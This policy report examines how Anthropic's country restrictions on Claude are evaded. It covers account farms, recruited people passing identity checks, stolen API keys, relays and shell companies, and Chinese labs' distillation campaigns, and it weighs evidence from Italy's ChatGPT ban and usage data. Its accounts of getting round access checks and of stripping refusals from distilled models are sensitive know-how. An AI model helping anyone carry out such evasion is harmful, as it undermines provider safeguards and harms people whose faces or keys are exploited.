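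In April 2026, Anthropic introduced identity checks that were meant to be harder to fake. Anthropic says that signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger a check, and that it bans accounts that fail. According to Qian, suppliers can respond by using AI to forge documents and faces, or by finding real people to take the check for them. In the second case, agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa or Latin America and recruit people willing to verify an account in person.

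Qian gives no figures for this recruitment, so its scale is unknown. A better-documented precedent is Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Traders collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each.

If a verified Claude account also cost about $30, a farm that opens accounts to collect $5 of free credit would lose money on each one, so checking every new account would end that business. A supplier with a stolen card and hundreds of dollars of usage to sell could easily pay that much. Because Anthropic checks only some accounts, even the free-credit farms may survive despite losing a few accounts.

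People who sell images of their faces risk lasting harm because they can't change their face as they could a password. Buyers can use the images to open bank accounts in their names, invent employment records or make deepfakes, and the person pictured may have to deal with the police or a lender. Qian notes that many of these people are already disadvantaged. Stricter checks could make the problem worse by increasing demand for real faces, although nobody has counted how many people have sold theirs to get past Anthropic's check.

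Anthropic has also tried to recognise resold accounts by how people use them. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* mentions a fingerprinting system that Anthropic built to detect account abuse in Asian time zones. Anthropic has since said it will remove the system because it has developed other detection methods.

Alibaba is the clearest example of how a company can keep its access after a ban. According to Anthropic, people affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that several companies shared suppliers. A customer of these suppliers doesn't have to create new accounts after a ban, because the supplier already has others.

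Anthropic reports that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but gives no figures for the days immediately before and after the ban, so the second pool may have replaced all or only some of the lost traffic. In another case, Anthropic found a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Its operator logged in through servers that a previously banned account farm had also used. Either the farm's owners had come back, or they shared a supplier with the new relay.

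The number of accounts closed is a poor measure of how much access a ban removes, because usage per account varies widely. In one campaign, Anthropic linked more than 1,500 accounts to about 400,000 requests from Xiaomi, or roughly 270 per account. In another, the Chinese laboratory Zhipu used 273 accounts, and Anthropic counted about 770,000 exchanges in ten days in one part of Zhipu's operation. That is about 2,800 per account, about ten times Xiaomi's rate.

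### Stolen keys

Some suppliers steal API keys or cloud passwords from paying customers instead of opening accounts, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with the security firm Mandiant, describes victims who received fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Underground markets now trade in credentials for language models, and thieves can profit at any price because they pay nothing for the usage.

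Much of the searching for keys is automated. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign against AI servers left exposed to the internet. Attempts to break in began within hours of a server appearing in public scan results.

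Sign-up checks don't stop people from using stolen keys, because the victim has already passed the checks. They could even make theft more attractive, since a key from an established business becomes more valuable when new accounts are harder to open. But criminals would steal keys even if no country were banned, because someone else pays the bill, so not all of these thefts are a side effect of access restrictions.

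A stolen key, unlike a farmed account, has a victim who gets the bill and has a strong reason to report it, whereas everyone involved in a relay wants the arrangement to continue. Spending limits and alerts can therefore reduce the damage without identifying the thief. But victims don't always notice quickly, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for three weeks.

### Has any control reduced volume or raised costs?

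The available figures suggest that the market is still large. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories, a figure quoted by Commsrisk. Between May and July, it attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba alone. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but these figures provide no evidence that the year's new controls reduced abuse. Lenhard, writing two months after the identity checks began, found price-comparison websites and affiliate programmes for relays, which are not typical of a shrinking market.

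Some evidence suggests that the market has shrunk. Four of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper. Providers may have driven them out, but small online businesses often close for other reasons, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause. They also didn't count new relays that opened over the same period. The pseudonymous blogger gogoduck912 says the market collapsed in a single week. If it did, much of it survived. Team Cymru was still finding tens of thousands of relays in September, and the resellers in Haidian were in business in November.

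No published study has shown that a particular control reduced the volume of resold access. The evidence that controls raise costs is stronger, though still indirect. Recruiting people to pass identity checks takes more work than buying a phone number, and relays that keep changing accounts waste their customers' credit. Even with these added costs, resold access is still advertised at far below the official price.

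A more useful measure would be the cost per day of a working account, based on what pools pay suppliers for it and how long it lasts. If a new check raised the price of an account from $10 to $30 and cut its life from 20 days to five, the cost per day would rise from 50 cents to $6. Retail prices might barely move if the relay was splitting an expensive subscription among customers or selling their data. Anthropic knows how long the accounts it catches have survived, and account suppliers know what they charge. Combining the two would show which controls hurt the trade.

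To deal with replacement accounts, Anthropic says it works to attribute suspicious activity to a specific organisation "instead of banning proxy accounts individually", which allows broader action. It still closes the accounts, but what it has learned about one pool can help it find the next. Alibaba can buy another 5,000 accounts, for example, but it will probably use them to collect the same kind of training data.

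This approach works better against large laboratories than against the rest of the market. A relay may serve thousands of unconnected programmers, and its operators are hard to find. Fifteen of the 17 relays in Zhang and colleagues' study were run by individuals who gave no clear information about who they were. Organisations can hide too. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. Even when Anthropic identifies the right company, it can do little on its own beyond closing more accounts. Feldman argues that the US government has the tools to pursue the resellers.

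## How much capability leaks through distillation?

A lab that trains a model on Claude's outputs keeps whatever the model has learned, even after Anthropic closes the lab's accounts. By September 2026, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of training on Claude's outputs, and it has published how many exchanges most of them had with Claude. Those counts don't measure how much the labs' models improved, and people who build such models disagree about that.

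### How outputs become training data

The laboratory starts with its own model, called the student, which has already learned to write by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. The stronger model is called the teacher. In the technique that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next word. A rival can't use that technique on Claude because customers see only Claude's output text, not those probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" to mean training on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote.

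The simplest version is imitation, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. The laboratory writes prompts that cover a skill, such as fixing bugs, sends them to the teacher and saves the good answers. It then trains the student on these prompts and answers, adjusting the student's parameters to give a higher probability to each word the teacher wrote. After enough examples, the student answers new prompts much as the teacher would.

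A student can also learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt (for example, by running tests on the code), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The student has to make the attempts itself, but the teacher can write the tasks. Anthropic says distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of these tasks.

No software test can check whether a legal memo is good. For work like this, the laboratory can give the teacher model a marking scheme, have it grade the student model's attempts, and use the grades in place of test results. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude this way, and that Zhipu used it to judge Zhipu's own models' outputs and to filter training data.

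Grading is harder to defend against than imitation. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it answers, so that a student model learns less from saved answers. But a grade is useful to the student model even without an explanation.

### The disclosed campaigns

Anthropic's figures come mainly from its February and September 2026 reports. An exchange is one request and its answer, so a single coding session can produce hundreds.

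| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million | No period given |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | No period given |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | No period given |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
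| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The totals cover such different periods that they can't be used to rank the laboratories. DeepSeek's total for July is about half of Moonshot's for May to July, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests per day. DeepSeek's July total is also about 80 times its figure in the February report, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

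Not every exchange produced training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. One of its customers, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and did not know it was using Claude. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. Zhipu used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected.

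Almost all of these numbers come from Anthropic, and other publications often repeat them. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published a report on the subject in October 2026. The report's web companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges, which it takes from Anthropic's February and June disclosures and labels as unverified allegations. The total includes 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one for the 151 million, so the two counts can't be added together.

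The accusations have some separate support. In a disclosure quoted by Just Security, OpenAI reported that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs automatically and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. China's internet regulator also seems to think the accusations deserve attention. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people who spoke to the outlet, that the regulator is investigating whether the two companies sent sensitive user data to Claude.

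### Buying other people's conversations

A laboratory can collect Claude's outputs without prompting Claude, by buying other users' conversations. Some Chinese developers told Qian that relays sell their customers' conversations. According to Anthropic's September report, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors. The vendors got them from third-party apps and routing services (which pass requests on to many different models) that had recorded their users' conversations with Claude.

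Anthropic says MiniMax runs a relay through a shell company. The relay sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax built it to harvest training data. Anthropic may be right, but the evidence is circumstantial. A relay might also leave out Chinese models because people in China can get them directly.

Purchased logs are much harder to detect than a campaign, and their tasks are realistic, because thousands of unrelated people wrote the prompts for their own purposes. The buyer's main problem is quality, because a relay that secretly substitutes a cheaper model will also sell that model's transcripts.

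A country ban can help distillers in this trade and speed up the spread of capability, because each programmer it sends to a relay adds to the conversations the relay can sell. Nobody has published figures on the size of this effect. SenseTime's vendors also drew on ordinary apps, which would record conversations whether or not Anthropic banned anyone.

### Checking the American agencies' claims

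On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA (signals intelligence), CISA (civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI, made a much stronger claim than Anthropic had. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and think the Chinese government probably knows what the companies are doing.

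The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. Scale shows how much effort a company put into distillation, but it is weak evidence of how much of the model's ability came from it, since a company might collect a hundred million answers because they cost little.

They also list the American models that each company copied. Some of these came out too late to have trained the models in question.

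| Chinese model | Released | Listed source | Released | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No |
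| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes, but only just |

At least eight of the twelve models listed as sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came out after R1, which the agencies date to early 2025, and V3 is older still. The agencies say DeepSeek collected the data between late 2024 and mid-2025, before two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released. They may have used "R1" and "V3" to include later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, as MiniMax did with M2. DeepSeek may well have distilled every model on the list at some point, but the list doesn't show how much the original R1, which alarmed American investors, owed to American models.

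One entry involves no evasion at all, because Moonshot's sources include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

The claim about Kimi K3 could be true, but the timing is tight. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government's order took it offline from 12 to 30 June. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026), so it had less than three weeks of access to Fable before the launch. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it one of the largest open-weight models ever released. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a rough figure for a training run, so Fable's outputs could have shaped only the final stages of K3's training.

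That might still have helped, because these laboratories can move quickly. MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. However, the only distillation case involving Fable or Mythos in Anthropic's September report is Zhipu's attempt on Fable. Either the agencies have evidence about Moonshot that Anthropic left out, or they overstated Fable's role.

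### How much can a given volume teach?

In February, Lambert roughly converted the exchanges into tokens (words or parts of words), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. His estimate for MiniMax and Moonshot combined was 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks is enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training. By comparison, the Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model on about 20 billion tokens. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges little more than an experiment, with a negligible effect on its next model. That judgement is now out of date, because the July figure of 12.1 million exchanges would amount to 120 to 300 billion tokens under the same assumption.

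A much smaller amount can also teach a great deal. DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens by Epoch's count. A student with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with R1's own 79.8%. (A student with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, so the student has to be reasonably large.)

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's exchanges, about 1.5 million would still have gone through, almost twice what DeepSeek used. A restriction could therefore block nearly all traffic and still let through enough to train on.

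The comparison probably overstates what Alibaba could learn from 1.5 million exchanges. DeepSeek's students began far behind their teacher and could see R1's full reasoning, which Anthropic tries to withhold. Alibaba's Qwen models were already strong, so they had less to gain from each example. Lambert adds that data from a particular teacher sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Anthropic says it got significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but it hasn't said how large the gains were or how many exchanges it used.

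A researcher could measure how the gain changes with volume by training copies of one student on, say, 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million exchanges, then testing them all on tasks that the exchanges didn't cover. Anthropic has the model and the budget to run this experiment. If most of the gain came from the first million exchanges, blocking accounts would achieve little unless Anthropic caught almost all of them. If the gain kept growing, closing each account would slow the copier down.

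Epoch tried to measure the benefit of distillation in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation makes a tenfold gap "several times" smaller without closing it. If "several" means three, a laboratory with a tenth of Anthropic's computing power could perform as if it had three tenths.

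The evidence behind this estimate is thin. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch treats a sixfold saving as an upper limit. Savings were much larger on a few mathematics and science tests. Epoch suspects that distilled models do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. If so, benchmark scores would overstate how much capability has leaked.

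### Would Chinese laboratories fall far behind without it?

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks Chinese laboratories could manage without distillation. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and says it does so because paying human experts to write examples is slow and expensive. Chinese laboratories could hire experts too, if they had to. Distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and the big improvements come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that it could skip the starting examples, although the result was less efficient and a little odd.

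Microsoft has gone further than DeepSeek's experiment. *Do your capabilities homework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as a roughly frontier-level model trained without distillation. Beren doubts that Microsoft removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its data, because such reasoning is now all over the internet. Microsoft also has far more computing power than Moonshot or MiniMax, so its success doesn't show that they could do the same.

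Beren's argument is strongest for imitation, but the laboratories also used Claude for reinforcement learning. Beren says the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied, reliable tasks and accurate checks of the results. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training environments, and Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests. Cutting off Claude would therefore affect the stage Beren considers most important, as well as the initial imitation. The laboratories could still do this work with their own models, but more slowly or less well.

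Outside experts mostly think that distillation helps but explains only part of Chinese laboratories' progress. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. Lambert doesn't consider it crucial to how well Chinese laboratories do the later stages of training. Moonshot clearly did a lot of its own work on K3. Notes on its technical report, *Kimi K3*, describe nine specialised versions that Moonshot trained by reinforcement learning and then combined into one model.

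Some writers think these judgements understate how much distillation helps. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the benefit compounds, because a better model today helps a laboratory build the next one. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* points out that companies also have good reason to keep quiet about distillation, since admitting it would undermine China's claims of technological self-reliance. The published record, including the innovations Chan cites, will therefore tend to leave it out.

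Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models don't establish how much distillation has contributed. SCSP tracks the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. China's best model was about 26 points behind in September 2023, about 3 behind in January 2025, when R1 came out, and about 9 behind by November 2025. So most of the catching up happened before late 2024, the earliest date that the American agencies give for these campaigns, and the gap widened during 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that distillation is the core of Chinese progress. But laboratories may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown even more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP warns that benchmark data can't separate a laboratory's own progress from what it gained by distilling.

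A laboratory that doesn't distil would make a useful comparison. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may be one. Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), an opinion essay whose title means "The founders of China's large models are politically foolish", says ByteDance prohibits distillation because its fight over TikTok taught it how an American company can turn a commercial dispute into a national security issue. ByteDance is also absent from both Anthropic's and the agencies' lists of laboratories. If its models have kept pace with those of Alibaba and Moonshot, the other laboratories probably didn't need Claude as much as the agencies believe. However, the only evidence for the prohibition is one commentator's word, and ByteDance has more money and computing power than most of its rivals.

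### China's replies

China's government denies the accusations and also defends distillation. On 27 July, the commerce ministry responded to American officials' accusation that Moonshot had built K3 by distillation. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, its spokesperson said that Chinese models come out very close to American ones and already lead in some abilities, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comments that the ministry rejects the charge while arguing that everybody does it.

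The release dates are some evidence against the claim that K3 learned from Fable. They are weaker evidence against distillation in general, because a Chinese model can come out alongside one American model after learning from the previous one. A lead in some abilities doesn't rule out distillation either. K3 beat every leading American model at front-end coding (building what a website's visitors see) in blind tests, but Lambert notes that a student model can overtake its teacher. He credits much of the lead that a version of Claude Sonnet once had over the larger Opus to Anthropic's own distillation.

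The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to get the text.

In its second reply, on 9 September, the ministry called the "broad geographic restrictions" in some American companies' user agreements unfair terms (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It also said it suspected the US government of making its allegations to endorse those restrictions.

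The companies have said less. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from original improvements to the model's architecture, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026), but K3 could have benefited from its training data as well. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times reported on the accusation against it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said that Chinese companies had advanced with lawful data. They also noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used without permission to train Claude.

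Both Chinese and American critics say the distillation accusation is made too broadly. Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading laboratories, complains in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that many people blame the whole country when Anthropic had accused only three of its many laboratories. Anthropic has since accused more, which weakens his complaint. The essay on Huxiu argues that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three separate offences: breaking a contract, creating false accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests. An access restriction such as an identity check can make false accounts harder to open, but it can't stop an approved customer from breaking the contract.

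### Do safeguards carry over?

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards, and by September it said outright that the safeguards do not transfer.

Some safeguards can't transfer through distillation. A student model trained on Claude's answers can't acquire the separate classifiers that screen them. It would pick up some of Claude's habit of refusing harmful requests if its training examples included refusals, but a laboratory that wants coding skill will collect few of those and can delete them. In an April memo quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the stronger accusation that distillation allows companies to "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models.

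Distillation doesn't force a laboratory to release an unsafe model, though, because the laboratory can still train the student model to refuse whatever requests it chooses. DeepSeek apparently asked Claude for inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic thinks it did so to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. A laboratory that skips safety training will also produce an unsafe model even if it never uses Claude. DeepSeek's R1-0528 did badly in the US government's jailbreaking test, but we can't tell from that result whether distillation or DeepSeek's own priorities were responsible.

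Distillation mainly adds to the danger by making a poorly protected model more capable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes the risk as someone replicating capabilities without the matching safety measures. If the laboratory publishes the model's weights, as Moonshot does, anyone can then remove the remaining refusals.

More importantly, Anthropic claims that in its own research, distillation helped a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful for almost everything. It hasn't published the results. If they hold up, Anthropic's screening of dangerous topics does little to stop this kind of leak. A distiller could collect only harmless programming exercises, which no classifier for biological weapons would block,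 and still end up with a model that is better at biology.

### Did the country ban cause this?

Laboratories would have good reason to distil Claude even if Anthropic welcomed Chinese customers. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the campaigns a breach of their terms of service because the aim was to train competing models. A laboratory in California doing the same would also break the terms. So without a ban, Alibaba could buy Claude openly for ordinary office work but would still want to hide its distillation.

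US limits on selling advanced chips to China probably create more of the demand for distillation than restrictions on model access do. Lambert sees distillation as a shortcut for laboratories that can't get enough chips, and getting hold of a banned model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. But Anthropic argues that distillation at this scale itself needs advanced chips, so chip controls limit it. Both could be true, because the controls could make distillation more appealing while reducing how much a laboratory can do with the model outputs it collects.

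The ban should at least make distillation more expensive, since false accounts cost money. If, for illustration, an average exchange cost 10 cents at Anthropic's official prices, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million, or about $3 million with a typical relay discount of 80%. Alibaba can afford either amount, and getting round the ban might even be cheaper than paying official prices. The American agencies report that Chinese companies already save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

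The ban doesn't seem to have limited the scale much either, judging by Alibaba's traffic. According to ASIS, a House committee found that Chinese users and companies kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after American laboratories tightened controls in response to DeepSeek. Alibaba might have sent far more traffic without a ban, but a customer openly sending that much would also have attracted attention.

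The ban's effect on detection is harder to judge. It gives Anthropic a reason to close an account as soon as it finds signs of use from China, without having to prove distillation. But it also sends ordinary Chinese programmers to the same relays that the laboratories use, where their requests make distillation harder to spot. Suppose a relay network handles 1 million requests a day, of which 100,000 (10%) are for distillation. If Anthropic lifted the ban and 80% of the other requests moved to direct accounts, 180,000 ordinary requests would remain, and distillation would make up 36% of the relay's traffic. The laboratories' requests would stand out more, but Anthropic would have lost an easy reason to close the accounts.

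Offering models only to approved organisations seems to have worked better. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it released this way. A distiller would have had to go through one of about 200 Glasswing partners and could not have hidden among anonymous customers. However, these models had been available for only a few months, and Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices. It has since invited more cybersecurity and biomedical organisations to apply, which gives a distiller more organisations to go through.

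## What happened when whole countries were cut off?

When a whole country loses access to a model, researchers can compare that country with others where access didn't change. Several teams have done this for ChatGPT. They looked mainly at 2023, when models were much weaker and the checks were easier to get past, so their results don't show how well today's identity checks work.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

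On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. The ban began the next day and ended on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. It was meant to protect privacy rather than to keep AI away from dangerous people, but it cut off a whole country with almost no warning.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the ban's effect on programmers by tracking more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They measured how Italian users' activity changed after the ban and subtracted the change among Austrian and French users over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. Italian users' output seemed to fall by about 50% in the first two working days and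 then recover.

That figure covers only software releases, meaning finished versions that other people can download, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity did not change significantly.

The paper that replaced this one, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), does not include the 50% drop. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and finds no significant overall change in output during the first four working days. Less experienced users, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their suggested changes, though the effect soon shrank. ChatGPT's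 code may have been wrong often enough in 2023 to slow these users down, or ChatGPT may have distracted them. The clearest loss was in closing issues (resolving reported problems). The chance that a user did this on a given day fell by roughly a third, from a low base of 1.4%.

Italians also looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index of search interest, then fell back over the next three days. People may have stopped searching because they had already installed a VPN, so the fall doesn't show that they gave up. A later study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), also found a rise in VPN searches. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week.

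These figures show that some people got around the ban, but not how many. Some people who searched for a VPN may not have installed one, and nobody counted how many of the new Tor users opened ChatGPT. The programmers' output can't be used to estimate the number either. If ChatGPT added 10% to a user's output and half of its users got around the ban, users' average output would fall by only about 5%, and the drop would be smaller in a sample that included people who had never used it. Italian programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, so someone whose output held steady might have been using a VPN, Copilot or neither.

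### Scientists in countries without legal access

China's exclusion from ChatGPT has lasted much longer than Italy's. It was also harder to get around, because opening an account required a foreign phone number as well as a foreign internet address. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in preprints, which are papers scientists post online before journal publication.

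Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts that scientists had written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. When they ran the classifier on newer preprints, it flagged about 22% of those from China by August 2023, compared with 11% from countries with legal access to ChatGPT. The gap appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot, the first major legal alternative in China, to the public at the end of that month.

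The classifier's mistakes don't seem to explain the gap. It flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, and its overall error rate was no higher for the restricted countries. Foreign co-authors can't explain the gap either, because the researchers counted a preprint as restricted only if none of its authors had legal access.

Language is a more serious problem for the comparison. Chinese scientists who publish in English have more reason than Americans to polish their writing with ChatGPT, so they might use it more despite the ban. Bao and colleagues therefore compared restricted Asian countries with others, such as South Korea, where English isn't an official language either but ChatGPT was legal. Use was still about 2 percentage points higher in the restricted countries. This comparison helps, but assumes that Korean and Chinese scientists were equally keen to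 have ChatGPT edit their English.

A country's mix of fields could also skew the comparison, because computer scientists used ChatGPT more than most researchers. After the researchers adjusted for field, restricted countries were still ahead by about 8 points in biology and medicine and 2 points in computer science, physics and related subjects. But the adjustment for biology and medicine was crude, since it only separated computational subfields from all the others.

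ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot for its first ten weeks, so any chatbot use the classifier found then was almost certainly of ChatGPT. Use in those weeks didn't differ significantly between the two groups of countries. But so few scientists had started using it that the share of biology preprints flagged seems to have been barely above the false-alarm rate. A ban that stopped half of the users would have been hard to detect.

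Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science, but note that scientists may be savvier or more motivated than other workers. Their method depends on the vocabulary of one early model, so researchers would need to rebuild it to measure how people use today's models.

### Does Singapore's traffic come from China?

More recent evidence comes from an Anthropic index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, meaning people there used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict. A year later, Singapore ranked second of 121 countries, behind Australia, according to Ang (2026) in *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*. Some of Singapore's use may be the rerouted Chinese traffic that Qian hints at.

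Anthropic thinks income may explain much of the high use in countries like Singapore. Across countries, 1% higher income per person goes with about 0.7% higher use. But Denmark scored only 2.1 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with Singapore's 4.6. For income alone to explain that gap, Singapore would have to be about three times as rich as Denmark, and it isn't.

That is consistent with rerouted traffic but doesn't prove that there is much of it. Anthropic gave Australia a score of 4.1 in February 2026, and Australia isn't known as a route for Chinese users. Singapore's own users could plausibly give it a score as high as Australia's, which would leave only about a tenth of its traffic unexplained.

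Rerouting seems to distort the figures for at least one country. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), a reanalysis of the index, found that the Seychelles had a score many times higher than any comparable country's, and concluded that VPN and proxy traffic plausibly accounted for most of it. The country scores also come mainly from Claude's consumer app, so they miss requests that relays send through the API.

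Anthropic could estimate how much of Singapore's traffic comes from China by measuring how far that traffic falls during China's long public holiday at the start of October, when Singapore is at work. If 20% of the traffic came from China and the holiday halved that part, the total would fall by 10%. Time of day wouldn't help, because Singapore and China share a time zone, and language wouldn't settle the question, because many Singaporeans write in Chinese.

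### Where OpenAI's Chinese customers could go

People who lose a model can also switch to another one. In June 2024, OpenAI warned developers in China by email that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting 9 July. Until then, it had enforced its limits only lightly, according to the newsletter *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*. An industry insider told the South China Morning Post that Chinese start-ups had been paying for OpenAI's models and building apps on them.

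Chinese AI companies began courting these customers within days. Alibaba and nearly ten other developers responded, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. TechNode (2024) and the Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China* describe some of the other offers. The free tokens worked only with the company's own models.

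| Company | Free tokens | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 50 million | Extra tokens to match the customer's OpenAI usage, and free migration |
| Alibaba | 22 million | Migration services for app developers |
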